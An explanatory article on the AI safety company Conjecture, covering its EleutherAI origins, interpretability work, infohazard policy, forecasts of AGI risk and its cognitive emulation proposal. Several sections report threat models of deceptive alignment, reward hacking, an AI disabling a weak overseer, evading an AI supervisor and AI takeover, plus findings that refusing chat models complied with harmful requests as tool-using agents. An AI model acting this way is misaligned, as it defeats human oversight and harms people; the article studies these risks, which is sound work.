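# Conjecture: cognitive emulation, and campaigning against superintelligence

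## Conjecture from its founding to the 2022 change of direction

Conjecture is a London AI safety company. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it to research AI alignment, and announced it in April 2022. Within a year they had replaced most of their first research programme with one they called cognitive emulation. Its leaders later argued their case to the public in *The Compendium* (2024), a long online text, and to legislators through the campaign group ControlAI.

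Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most of the mental work humans do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of that work. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. This is hard partly because people struggle to write down what they intend, and partly because a system can behave well in tests for reasons that no longer hold outside them.

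A general agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and across many kinds of task. A system told to "run this shop" would count if it made a plan, ordered stock and revised the plan when sales fell, whereas a program that answers one question hardly would.

Engineers train most modern AI systems end to end, as one large neural network, instead of designing separate parts and joining them. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the outputs are good. A large language model is a network trained this way to predict the next piece of a text. No one writes the network's intermediate steps or can simply read them off after training.

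### From EleutherAI to Conjecture

Before Conjecture, Leahy and Black founded EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers, with Leo Gao in July 2020 on the chat platform Discord. The volunteers wanted to copy GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had just announced but not released. Leahy still had access to some specialised computer chips from an earlier attempt to copy GPT-2, but EleutherAI's members wrote in a light-hearted history of their first year that they had not expected to get very far. They published the Pile, a large collection of training text, on New Year's Day 2021, two GPT-Neo models in March, and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J a few months later. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in early 2022 and was for a time, by EleutherAI's own account, the largest open-source language model in the world.

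Safety was already one of the volunteers' motives. They argued that companies have reasons to play down the risks of their models, and that outside researchers could study those risks only if someone gave them a large model. The group also did its daily work in public. In *EleutherAI* (2022), a paper on their methods, members wrote that they knew of no other major research lab that worked primarily this way.

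Accounts of when Conjecture started differ. Some say late 2021, when the founders had a handful of staff. Pablo, who created the company's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 2022, and the company itself gives March 2022, when it had three founders and five employees. Most of the early staff had also come from EleutherAI. Alfour, by contrast, had run Marigold, a firm that developed software for the Tezos cryptocurrency. Leahy and Black gave up leading EleutherAI to concentrate on Conjecture, though Leahy was to sit on EleutherAI's board. EleutherAI announced this when it became a non-profit institute in early 2023.

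In its founding announcement, Conjecture (2022) promised "prosaic" alignment research, meaning research based on the assumption that the first AGI will come from current kinds of machine learning. The founders expected AGI soon and broadly accepted the scaling hypothesis, the view that making today's networks larger will get them most of the way there. They chose to set up a venture-backed, for-profit company because they thought this would let them raise money quickly while leaving them free to expand the research. In April 2022 they planned to study end-to-end systems and learn how to align them, but the programme that replaced this plan rests on the belief that nobody will learn how in time.

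### The research of 2022

Much of the experimental work was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out piece by piece what a trained network computes. A developer who could do this might find a dangerous tendency by inspecting the network instead of waiting for it to show in behaviour. Single neurons are the natural place to start, but many of them respond to unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both dog noses and metal poles. A neuron in the language model GPT-2 responded to commas in lists and to words such as "small" and "tired". Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, in which a network that has more features to represent than neurons must store them as overlapping patterns of activity, or directions, which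 interfere with one another.

Black and colleagues proposed a different unit of description, the polytope. In the simplest networks they considered, each neuron computes max(0, *w*·*x* + *b*), where *x* is the input, *w* the neuron's weights and *b* its bias. The neuron is on when the input lies on one side of the flat boundary *w*·*x* + *b* = 0, and its output is zero on the other side. Together, the neurons' boundaries divide the space of possible inputs into regions called polytopes. Within a polytope the same neurons stay on, so the whole network reduces to a single affine map, *y* = *Ax* + *c*, and a direction should keep its meaning when scaled up or down. The map changes across a boundary. Each polytope has a code, a string of ones and zeros showing which neurons are on, and polytopes whose codes differ in only a few places tend to have similar maps. On this view, a feature is a group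 of neighbouring polytopes.

The team tested predictions from this picture. They expected each small region of the space to carry one meaning, and most of the clusters they found did have a single theme, such as strings of DNA or a particular emotional state. But the directions they extracted with a standard statistical method were largely single-themed too, so the result gives the polytope view little advantage over the older one. They also expected boundaries to be more densely packed between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They found this in a trained network but not in an untrained one. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew in the higher layers.

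Another prediction of the polytope account did less well. Scaling up a network's internal response to an image eventually changes the classification (from cougar to cheetah, for example). The account implied that these changes should happen where polytope boundaries are dense, but many happened where they were sparse. The number of polytopes also grows exponentially with the number of neurons, which makes polytopes far harder to reason about than directions. The researchers wrote that they were "not sure" whether the gains outweighed these drawbacks.

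Lee Sharkey, who co-led that paper with Black, also led work on sparse autoencoders, which address superposition more directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained to rebuild the activity inside a model from a long list of candidate features, under a penalty that allows only a few to be active at once. If the method works, it separates the overlapping patterns so that each feature has one meaning. Other laboratories later adopted this technique widely, but not the polytope approach.

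The company's most visible conceptual work was the "simulators" account of language models, by two people who published jointly under the name janus. Earlier thinking about AI risk had often pictured an advanced system as an agent with a goal. Janus proposed that a GPT-type model is better understood as a simulator, which can continue any text in the manner of whatever process might have produced it. Janus called the characters and voices in the output "simulacra". A model that continues a detective story produces a detective who wants to catch the murderer, but the model itself need not want anything. This account shifts the focus of alignment from the model's goals to the kinds of characters a prompt can produce.

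Adam Shimi, previously an independent researcher, managed two philosophical projects. One was a study of the history and methods of alignment research, meant to recover ideas that others had abandoned too early. The other was Refine, an incubator whose five participants each tried to develop a research agenda as different as possible from existing ones.

### The infohazard policy

The founders had found dangerous information hard to handle in an open community, and at Conjecture they reversed the default of openness. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published on 29 July 2022, covers information that could speed up the arrival of AGI. This includes new code or theory for training networks faster. It even includes the fact that Conjecture has used, or is interested in using, a known technique for this purpose, since such news draws attention to the technique.

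Staff label every project secret, private or public. They may share a secret project only with people on a written list and a private one only with named groups, and by default they discuss both aloud rather than in writing. The rule is "need to know", inside the company as well as outside. To justify this, Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 21 per cent (0.95 to the power of 30). At 99 per cent each, it rises only to 74 per cent.

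Leahy, as "infohazard coordinator", has access to every secret and private project. Anyone may ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy must justify any refusal. A private project can be made public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture was considering the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano as trusted outsiders. An employee who leaks on purpose is fired immediately. Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate, unless he is the suspect, in which case Alfour decides.

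The policy required staff to treat any project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities as secret from the start, which limits how well outsiders can judge the company. The work Conjecture published in 2022 may be an incomplete sample of what it did, so its weaknesses do not prove that nothing better existed. Outsiders also cannot credit the company for results they have not seen.

### The company's verdict on itself

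In Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (23 November 2022), the founders and their colleague Chris Scammell drew on all of the company's work and wrote that most of their efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They called the current practical use of polytopes "negligible" because the framework did not let anyone do anything new with a network, and they thought the team had spent too long polishing it. They said the simulators post had been popular but had taken months, and that experienced researchers with their own intuitions about language models had not found it helpful. They thought the philosophical work had mostly pointed to the hard part of the problem without helping to solve it.

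Refine had introduced its participants to the field but had not led to the radically different agendas it was meant to produce, and Conjecture would not run another cohort in the foreseeable future. Other organisations had praised the infohazard policy, but none had publicly adopted one like it. Conjecture also criticised its own fundraising. It had courted the established funders of alignment research for too long, and for a few months had shaped its research to look good to them, which slowed the research down.

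Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) gave their projects severe marks, judging each by whether it brought a solution to alignment closer in the short time they thought remained. Few research groups would meet that standard after eight months. They also posted the text on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, where Ben Pace thanked them for separating "we shipped things we like" from "we made progress on alignment". He had found some of the janus posts and the infohazard policy thoughtful, even where he disagreed.

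The change followed from the verdict and from a shortage of money. The founders still believed that the field needed many different bets, but they could not pay for many, so they decided to concentrate on one unified agenda. They planned to run shorter experiments and publish rougher work. They set up a product team under the separate name Lemma Labs, and regretted not having started on products and venture capital sooner. In March they had doubted that coordination among AI developers and researchers was feasible, but by November they were working on it directly.

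In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) dates the first ideas for cognitive emulation to the late summer of 2022, so the search for a replacement had begun before the polytope work appeared in September. He wrote that no one had a solution to alignment, which he defines as building an AGI that wants what its users want. Conjecture would pursue the narrower aim of control, which he describes as building systems that do exactly what their users tell them and whose abilities and limits those users know. The company published its proposal in February 2023, with the stated goal of "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the company's article list.

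The two people behind janus left in late 2022. After Conjecture turned to cognitive emulation, many of its interpretability researchers also left, including Sharkey. Conjecture therefore began its new programme without many of the people who had produced its best-known research.

### Main events by date

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | EleutherAI publishes the Pile |
| Late 2021 | Conjecture begins, by some accounts |
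| Early 2022 | EleutherAI releases GPT-NeoX-20B |
| March 2022 | Conjecture begins, by its own account |
| 8 April 2022 | The founders announce the company |
| 29 July 2022 | Conjecture publishes its infohazard policy |
| 23 September 2022 | The polytope lens post appears |
| 23 November 2022 | Conjecture publishes its retrospective |
| Late 2022 | The authors of the simulators work leave |
| 11 December 2022 | Alfour and Paul Christiano debate alignment in writing |
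| Early 2023 | EleutherAI becomes a non-profit institute; Conjecture releases Verbalize, a transcription product |
| 25 February 2023 | Conjecture proposes cognitive emulation |
| 15 February 2024 | Leahy declares the company "all in" on cognitive emulation |
| October 2024 | *The Compendium* appears |
| 2 December 2024 | Conjecture publishes its roadmap for cognitive software |

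## Why Conjecture thinks general agents cannot be aligned in time

Conjecture's turn to cognitive emulation rests on a forecast about timing. Gabriel Alfour and his colleague Andrea Miotti, who now leads ControlAI, published it on 18 February 2023, a week before the company proposed its alternative. In Conjecture's *AGI in sight* (2023) they wrote that humanity had reached "the end-game for AGI" and was losing. Their argument, filled out from the founders' other writing, runs as follows:

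1. AGI is near.
2. AI systems gain abilities faster than anyone learns how the systems work.
3. Nobody has a method for controlling a system more capable than its makers.
4. The developers are racing one another to build AGI.
5. Therefore alignment will not arrive before AGI does.

The founders worry about systems more capable than their makers because they do not expect AGI to stay at the human level. *The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, argues that an AI able to do everything a person can do on a computer could also do AI research. It would then improve itself and quickly become superintelligent.

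### Too slow, not impossible

Conjecture claims only that someone will probably build AGI before anyone finds a reliable way to align it. Its arguments don't imply that alignment is impossible.

Conjecture's staff fairly consistently say that alignment is unlikely to be solved in time. Miotti and Alfour were "not hopeful that full alignment can be solved anytime soon". Leahy and his co-authors think that living safely alongside superintelligence would take breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel prize, billions or trillions of dollars, and progress in fields that have resisted scientific understanding. They "suspect" there is not enough time. Conjecture's *An introduction to Alignment* recommends buying time first while working on more limited problems, which suggests that the company thinks alignment can eventually be solved.

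In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. Miotti and Alfour wrote that RLHF and similar fine-tuning "can't solve alignment", even with more data, because these methods do not deal with a model that deceives its raters. They therefore rule out today's main training methods as a full solution, and expect the search for a better one to take too long.

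Conjecture's claim that AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to align it could be wrong in more ways than a claim that alignment is impossible. AGI may come late, alignment research may speed up, or developers may choose to wait. The claim also implies that delay is useful, since each extra year before AGI is another year in which someone might learn how to align it.

### How near AGI is

In February 2023, Miotti and Alfour saw a "significant probability" of AGI in less than five years. They pointed to recent systems that played many games, controlled robots, or handled images and speech, and wrote that they could think of no remaining obstacle likely to take more than six months of serious effort to overcome. *The Compendium* similarly claims that progress now depends on resources rather than new insights.

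They also asked readers who did see a major obstacle to say so in the comments without saying what it was. This fits the company's infohazard policy, since naming an obstacle might help someone remove it. But it makes the claim very hard to check in public, because they asked people to withhold the best counter-evidence.

If progress depends on resources, a shortage could slow it. *The Compendium* named electricity as the likeliest early limit and compared the use of AI data centres to the yearly consumption of 1,000 average American households. A reader recalculated the comparison. An average household uses 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 1.23 kilowatts, while xAI's data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 specialised chips, drew about 150 megawatts, as much as some 121,000 households. The original figure roughly fits the total energy needed to train one model of GPT-4's size, but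 the limit on growth is the power a site must supply at every moment. The authors promised to check their numbers.

The correction makes the limit look much tighter than originally suggested, though it does not show that companies will fail to overcome it by spending more. According to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement on AI safety research, this year's investment in AI is on track to exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies.

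### What Conjecture's own staff expected

In April 2023 Conjecture polled its employees on when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and 23 replied (Sala, 2023, *Conjecture internal survey*). The first question on danger was how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second was about the same outcomes from AI by any route, including deliberate misuse. For loss of control, the median of 22 answers was 70 per cent and the mean was 59 per cent. For all routes together, the median was 80 per cent and the mean was 71 per cent. No answer to either question was below 10 per cent.

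These numbers cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, although the survey's title mentions only extinction. Neither question set a time limit, which was the respondents' main complaint. Sala guessed that most had this century in mind. The answers also reflect how much the respondents expected safety work, including their own, to help.

Staff estimated the date of AGI using a definition from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Sala counted 18 answers. Most people's central estimate was either 2030 or 2035. Sala thought the Metaculus forecast, which was 2031, had probably anchored the staff's answers. These dates are a little later than *AGI in sight* might suggest. Most of the company's employees did not think AGI was more likely than not to arrive within five years.

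One reader of the *Conjecture internal survey* objected that the results would look much the same whether or not the danger was real. Leahy had founded Conjecture on the assumption that little time was left, and the reader recalled him putting the chance of catastrophe at about 90 per cent. Organisations tend to attract people who agree with their leaders. The reader added that similar numbers from Facebook's AI staff would be much stronger evidence. The objection is sound. The survey is good evidence of what people at Conjecture believed, but it adds almost nothing to the case that they were right.

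In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential security, many of them leaders in AI safety, gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Although they had also chosen to work on such dangers, their median was less than a third of the 80 per cent at Conjecture. The two groups were close on timing, with the summit attendees giving a median date of 2033 for an even chance of AGI.

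AI researchers in general expected a longer wait. In a 2023 survey, they gave even odds that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, and even odds that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. The two descriptions sound nearly alike, so the 69-year gap suggests that such forecasts depend heavily on the wording of the question. Between 38 and 51 per cent of these researchers, also depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, compared with everyone who answered at Conjecture.

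Conjecture's predicted dates for AGI are therefore not unusual among people who work on AI safety. But it is far more pessimistic than they are about what happens when AGI arrives, and that pessimism must come from its premises about understanding and control.

### Growth without understanding

Miotti and Alfour offered GPT-3 as their example. It had many abilities that nobody had predicted, and people found them only by using the model after OpenAI had trained it. More than two years later, users were still finding new ones.

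In *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*, Leahy (2023) gave two reasons why mechanistic interpretability, which Conjecture had worked on in 2022, would not be a sufficient remedy. The technical reason is that an AGI would do much of its thinking outside its own network. It would keep notes, write and run programs, call on other systems and learn as it went. A researcher who could read every number in the network would still see only part of the process, and would also need a model of the system's surroundings and of how it learns.

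Leahy's other reason is political. He expected AI companies to use most interpretability findings to make their models more capable, because the companies have little incentive to give up such gains or to submit to monitoring. He called the work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic "brilliant" but thought it was then doing more for the company's image than for safety.

Some readers disputed the technical point. One argued that a language model's surroundings are just text, which researchers can inspect. Another thought an AGI would keep its thinking inside the network, because moving data in and out is slow. A third pointed out that AI systems could already write software, run it, and use other companies' systems. The first objection applies less as developers connect models to more tools in this way.

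Support for Conjecture's premise has also come from within mechanistic interpretability, a field that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind helped to found. Wiblin reports in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead" and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

Not understanding a system does not necessarily make it impossible to control. A critic of *The Compendium* compared AI systems to generals. No government can read or edit its generals' minds, yet most countries do not suffer constant coups, and developers have far more access to a model than a state has to an officer. Another reader replied that coups are rare because a plotter needs the help of many people, any of whom might report the plot. A billion copies of an AI model might not face the same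 difficulty, because they can share the same values and receive the same changes at once, so they may act more like one agent than like an army. The comparison with generals therefore fails at an important point, because officers are restrained largely by the independence of the other people involved.

### Whether early tests can be trusted

The most thorough challenge to Conjecture's pessimism came from Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, who debated the subject in writing with Alfour on 11 December 2022, before Conjecture published *AGI in sight*. Christiano was one of the researchers Miotti and Alfour later recommended to their readers.

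Alfour was pessimistic mainly because alignment researchers get poor feedback on their work. "Intelligence" and "alignment" are large, abstract ideas, and people are bad at breaking such ideas into measurable parts. He gave psychology, sociology and philosophy as examples. He also expected sudden changes in how AI systems store and use information, especially once developers connected them to the outside world. Methods that had worked in the laboratory might then stop working.

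Christiano thought researchers could get good feedback on two kinds of failure. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores in ways its makers did not want. He was almost certain that researchers could study this in the laboratory, measure whether a remedy worked, and expect the result to carry over to more dangerous cases. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training only because good behaviour serves some other goal, which it will pursue later. If this turned out to be a real problem, he put the chance of studying it in the same way at over 50 per cent.

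He also thought that researchers could test most methods before failure became catastrophic. For example, if a safety plan requires people to understand how a model works internally, they can check whether they understand current models. And if AI systems often change how they represent information, researchers will have many such changes to study. So Alfour needed to explain why the decisive change would come too late to examine.

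They worked through a simple scheme for supervising an AI with AI. One network has two outputs. The planning output proposes actions, while the supervising output answers people's questions about what those actions would lead to. People use the answers to score the plans, and also score the answers for accuracy. Training then improves both outputs. Since both draw on the same network and data, Christiano hoped that the supervising output would have access to whatever information the planning output used, and that any plan to disempower humanity would get a low score. He saw two main ways this could fail. People's evaluations might not be good enough, or the planner might be deceptively aligned.

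Alfour proposed a test case in which the supervisor can judge plans that reach one day ahead, and the planner has learned to avoid bad ones. The planner then gains the ability to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous, which the supervisor approves. Christiano asked how the planner had learned to plan over years without first carrying out plans that long. However it had learned, he argued, the supervisor could learn the same way. Alfour suggested that the planner might search the internet for learning techniques and try ten until one worked. Christiano replied that the supervisor would see the results of those trials too.

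Alfour's better argument was that the planner would rely more and more on notes, tools and other programs, until most of the important thinking happened in a larger system that nobody had aligned. Leahy raised the same concern about interpretability. Christiano suspected that this only moved the problem elsewhere. If the first AI is hard to align because it will build or join a second one, Alfour still has to explain why the second is hard to align, and eventually identify a difficulty that doesn't depend on yet another AI.

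Alfour compared the process to human history, in which language, writing and markets changed what people pursued. He thought AI systems would go through such changes much faster. Christiano answered that their ability to notice and correct the changes would speed up as well, so speed alone proved nothing. Alfour agreed that he still had to show why the changes would outpace the corrections.

He did not get that far because time was running out. Christiano had shown a gap in the argument but accepted part of it. He agreed that a network with even a simple workspace, such as pencil and paper, could do kinds of thinking that never happen inside the network. Such a system could disempower everyone without any internal representation of doing so. Both men identified this as a main crux of their disagreement, and Christiano accepted that few of the technical tools he had in mind would help much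 with it.

Later experiments are relevant to the premise that nobody has a method of control, though they do not settle it. In the discussion of *The Compendium* in late 2024, one researcher described three new papers, including the researcher's own. All three found that chat models that refused to explain how to do something harmful would often do it when someone turned them into agents with tools. The models' good behaviour in chat had not fully carried over to their use as agents, much as Alfour had feared. But researchers found the failure in tests, before it had done great harm, as Christiano had predicted. Another reader pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had still refused in 85 per cent of cases. The researcher agreed that some smarter models did better, but still found the remaining gap worrying.

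### Racing and waiting

In February 2023, Miotti and Alfour knew of no regulation that slowed work on AGI, and no major laboratory that had slowed down or publicly shown interest in doing so. They listed eight arguments for continuing that they had heard more than once. Some people said that stronger AI would help with safety research, and others that a careful developer should build AGI before a careless one did. Some even hoped that a large accident would alert policymakers to the danger. Miotti and Alfour told readers to treat their account as biased, since they worked for a company that others could see as a competitor.

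Christiano predicted that between 5 and 50 per cent of total investment would go to alignment, depending on how serious the risk looked, while Alfour predicted 1 to 5 per cent. Alfour worried more that the money would not buy useful research, because funders struggle to tell good alignment work from bad. Christiano pointed out that this had little to do with racing, because developers could spend 30 per cent of their resources on alignment and still get nowhere. Part of what Alfour had attributed to competition was a claim about how hard alignment is.

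Christiano and Alfour also disagreed about how readily developers would delay. If the risks looked significant but subtle, Christiano expected developers to hold back for three to six months. In a typical scenario that ended badly, he expected one to two years, and he thought anything longer would be hard for political and institutional reasons. He thought developers would need evidence that an AI takeover had a real chance of success, along with laboratory cases in which an AI behaved well under a deliberately weak overseer, then disabled the overseer as soon as it could. He thought this would be enough to persuade OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Alfour expected people to dismiss such cases because they came from a laboratory, and he thought an AI in the real world would make no attempt until it was likely to succeed.

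Christiano admitted that such warnings could fail. People might see the demonstration but find the fault hard to fix, and resume development after a short pause. Deceptive alignment might never appear in the laboratory. Training with human raters might also produce a system that stays safe only while people can understand what it is doing, and tests run during that period would miss the later failure.

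Even if Christiano was right about developers' caution, Conjecture's conclusion could still hold, because a two-year delay helps only if alignment is less than two years behind. Developers also have more to gain from going ahead than they did. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* reports that revenue from the most advanced models grew by over 400 per cent in a year, and that AI safety incidents now affect millions of users. That growth strengthens the premise that developers have reason to race, although we can't infer from it what they will do when a test alarms them.

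### Whether research could catch up

If the only problem is that alignment research is too slow, faster research could defeat Conjecture's argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had spent a year on alignment research at OpenAI, accepts much of Conjecture's case in the *Superalignment* chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He writes that current methods will not scale to superhuman systems, but he expects researchers to "muddle through" because modern machine learning has turned out better for safety than it might have and many easy experiments remain undone.

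One proposal is to build an AI that is expert at AI research, have it solve alignment, and only then release AGI. Its supporters argue that such a system should be easier to make safe than AGI because research is a narrower task. Christiano had a milder version in mind, in which people align the machine-learning systems of the near future and those systems align later, stronger ones. Alfour objected that an AI would have to become useful for alignment before it became dangerous, and he did not know how anyone would arrange that. Outside Conjecture, *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues for using AI heavily in safety research but also warns against counting on an "AI scientist" to solve the problem.

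Other researchers now believe existing methods may be nearly good enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. The lower estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, so it conflicts with the premise that nobody has a method of control. One reason for the optimism is that leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values, and some now think the field is most of the way to solving alignment.

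The article rejects that conclusion, and one expert's change of mind is weak evidence about systems that do not yet exist. A model may also understand what people value without acting on it. Still, Conjecture has claimed a "consensus in the AI safety community" that there are no known techniques for making superintelligent systems safe. Aschenbrenner's view of current methods is consistent with that claim, but Dalrymple's estimate is hard to reconcile with it.

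## How cognitive emulation is meant to keep a system within human bounds

If nobody can align general agents in time, one alternative is to build AI that does useful work without being a general agent. Conjecture proposed this in *Cognitive Emulation*, a short post of 25 February 2023. A cognitive emulation, or CoEm, would reproduce human-like reasoning in steps that people can follow, and its abilities would stay close to a human's. Conjecture wanted it to be a bounded system, one whose possible abilities and effects the builders can limit and predict before anyone uses it.

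A bounded system is not necessarily an aligned one. Leahy described the difference to the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in June 2023, in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). He said that if you ask an aligned system to shoot you in the foot, it refuses and brings you flowers, but a CoEm "takes off the whole leg". Conjecture never offered the design as protection against careless or malicious users. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), which followed in July, described the hoped-for gain as a move from misalignment risk to misuse risk, meaning that harm would come from what people chose to do with the system rather than from aims it had picked up in training.

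The February proposal has five elements, and each of them limits the system in a different way.

### Emulating the reasoning and leaving out the brain

In computing, an emulator reproduces what another machine does without copying its parts. A laptop can run an old console's games although it contains none of the console's chips. Conjecture wanted to emulate human thought in this "logical" sense. A given step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it produced what a human mind would logically produce and nothing else happened unannounced in the background. Conjecture wanted to avoid what programmers call "leaks" in an abstraction, where hidden details underneath it affect the result.

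Whole-brain emulation, by contrast, would copy a particular person's brain into a computer. The economist Robin Hanson calls such copies "ems". Some people consider ems a fairly safe kind of AI because they trust a faithful copying process to produce a system that acts as the person would. But an em is as hard to understand as the brain it came from, whereas people are supposed to trust a CoEm because they can understand how the finished system works. Some readers missed this distinction. One asked how the plan differed from theoretical neuroscience, and another thought it meant building AI from simplified brain circuits, although Conjecture had ruled out simulating neurons.

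Conjecture described its aim as building systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Neither AlphaZero nor Deep Blue meets that description. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and nobody wrote down how it evaluates positions. Deep Blue combined hand-built chess knowledge with a very large search through possible moves. In comparing the two, Conjecture acknowledged that AlphaZero is simpler and much stronger, and that building understandable systems is slower.

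Deep Blue also shows that a CoEm would need a separate limit on its ability, in addition to understandable parts. Deep Blue's engineers knew how it worked, and it still beat the human world chess champion.

A human's reasons for playing well are also unclear. One commenter on Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, a club chess player rated about 1400, said they looked no further ahead than they had as a beginner, and had heard that grandmasters don't look much further either. To the commenter, most of the skill seemed to be an "entirely opaque intuition" that players train by solving puzzles and playing many games, and AlphaZero seemed to play in much the same way. If that is right, a program that plays well for human reasons may need a large, unreadable network at its centre.

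### Keeping track of Magic

Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody understands how. It applied the word to most of modern machine learning and much of human intuition. Developers usually give systems new abilities by putting more computing power into networks they cannot interpret, which adds Magic. Conjecture wanted to use as little Magic as possible, and to record where each piece was and why the system needed it.

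The model for this was the programming language Rust. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, checks that ordinary code uses memory safely. When programmers need an operation that the compiler cannot check, they must mark that code with the keyword "unsafe", so someone hunting for a memory fault knows where to start looking. A CoEm would label Magic in the same way.

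The analogy is imperfect because Rust's compiler enforces its guarantees everywhere outside code marked "unsafe", while nobody has a compiler that can check whether a system reasons as a human would. A mistake inside an "unsafe" block can also make otherwise correct code fail, and an error in a Magic step could likewise spread through a CoEm.

It helps to reduce the number of Magic steps as well as label them, because each one adds a chance of error. If a task needs 50 such steps, and each is independently right 99 per cent of the time, all 50 will be right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). With five steps, the figure is 95 per cent.

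Greenberg told Leahy that scientists often follow hunches they cannot explain, and that their work becomes open to inspection only when they defend it to others. Leahy largely agreed. He thought researchers could eventually reproduce intuition in a clean, readable form, but that this might take 50 years. He also thought language models already captured most of what a CoEm would need from intuition.

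Leahy's plan was to confine Magic to certain points and make everything that passes between them readable. He argued that human science already works like this. Intuition may weigh a vast number of small considerations at once, but to share them people have to compress them into words, equations and blueprints, and they can keep only about seven ideas in mind at a time. Leahy did not know how his own computer worked, but an unbroken chain of human explanations led to it, and no step required anyone to accept a superhuman leap. With enough patience, he could question the engineers, read the source code and study the physics of transistors.

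This argument is strongest where checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. A mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. A hunch about which supplier to trust is much harder to verify, and writing it down in plain words does not show whether the reasons behind it were good.

### Knowing the limits in advance

As developers train larger networks on more data, their average prediction error falls along a smooth curve called a power law. Conjecture pointed out that developers cannot predict from this curve which new abilities will appear. A system may therefore become dangerous without its makers noticing. Conjecture hoped that builders who understood every part of a CoEm could work out what it could do and keep its abilities within the human range.

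Three readers who had spent a few hours on the proposal together questioned this in a list they posted on 9 March 2023. They argued that neuroscientists who completely understood a two-year-old's brain could say what the child can do now, but not necessarily what the same brain will do at the age of 30. One of the three added that both people and advanced AIs can in principle compute anything, given enough time. She thought the important question was how quickly their errors become rare as they learn, and that this would be about as hard to predict for a readable system as for any other. A CoEm that stopped learning before its release would avoid much of the problem, but Conjecture did not specify whether CoEms would stop learning by then.

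In July, Conjecture turned the idea of a bound into four things its builders would avoid:

- They would not rely on ever larger models. They would assemble libraries of human-level routines, with small models trained for particular purposes.
- They would not build autonomous agents, or swarms of them. A person would stay involved.
- They would not use large black boxes where they could write the reasoning out explicitly.
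- They would not train a whole decision-making process end to end, because such training gives a system goals that nobody chose or understands.

These rules are more definite than anything in the February post, but one comes with an ambitious plan. In place of agents, Conjecture planned a "meta-system" that could reliably build a module for any task at the human level. Such a system would be very general, even if each module did only one job, so a good deal depends on who decides which modules it builds.

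### Staying where human experience applies

The fourth element draws on people's long experience of working with one another. Over thousands of years, they have built laws, firms and professions around human abilities, on the unstated assumption that nobody can read a million documents overnight or be in a thousand places at once. Conjecture reasoned that existing rules would keep working if an AI system had the same limits.

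Conjecture had a litmus test for whether its engineers were building CoEms or "just slightly fancier unaligned AGI". In any arrangement that includes people, it should be possible to swap the people for CoEms without breaking the arrangement or greatly changing how it behaves.

A bank might require two clerks to approve each large payment. If a CoEm replaces one of them and makes the same checks, the rule may work as before. If copies of one CoEm replace both, the second is likely to repeat any mistake the first makes, so the second approval protects very little, even if each copy does a clerk's job well.

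Readers also doubted that humans were a good standard. One commenter disputed Conjecture's claim that people know how to build systems that are safe at the human level, objecting that companies were racing to build dangerous AI and that even organisations that called themselves safety-minded had joined in. Another pointed out that food companies do not routinely and knowingly poison their customers and that medicine now does more good than harm, both improvements on Victorian times. A reply gave an example of how people get round safety rules. Some firms had begun adding sesame, an allergen, to their food so that they would no longer be responsible for keeping it out.

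Conjecture had partly anticipated this. It claimed that people know roughly where human thinking works well enough and where its failures stay tolerable, not that humans are naturally aligned or that their thinking would hold up under extreme conditions. Another reader complained that human minds are hard to read too, but a CoEm could improve on them here because its builders could edit it, erase its memory, restore an earlier version and run it through thousands of tests, none of which they can do with an employee.

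It is harder to say how much a human can do, because the upper limit of human ability is unknown and rises when people get better tools. One commenter noted that people were bad at arithmetic until someone invented a good way of writing numbers, and then became surprisingly good at it. The commenter added that the human range includes the skill to talk a guard into opening the door. But one reader thought the human standard would be unusually easy to put into law, since legislators could forbid any AI to do what you could not pay an employee to do.

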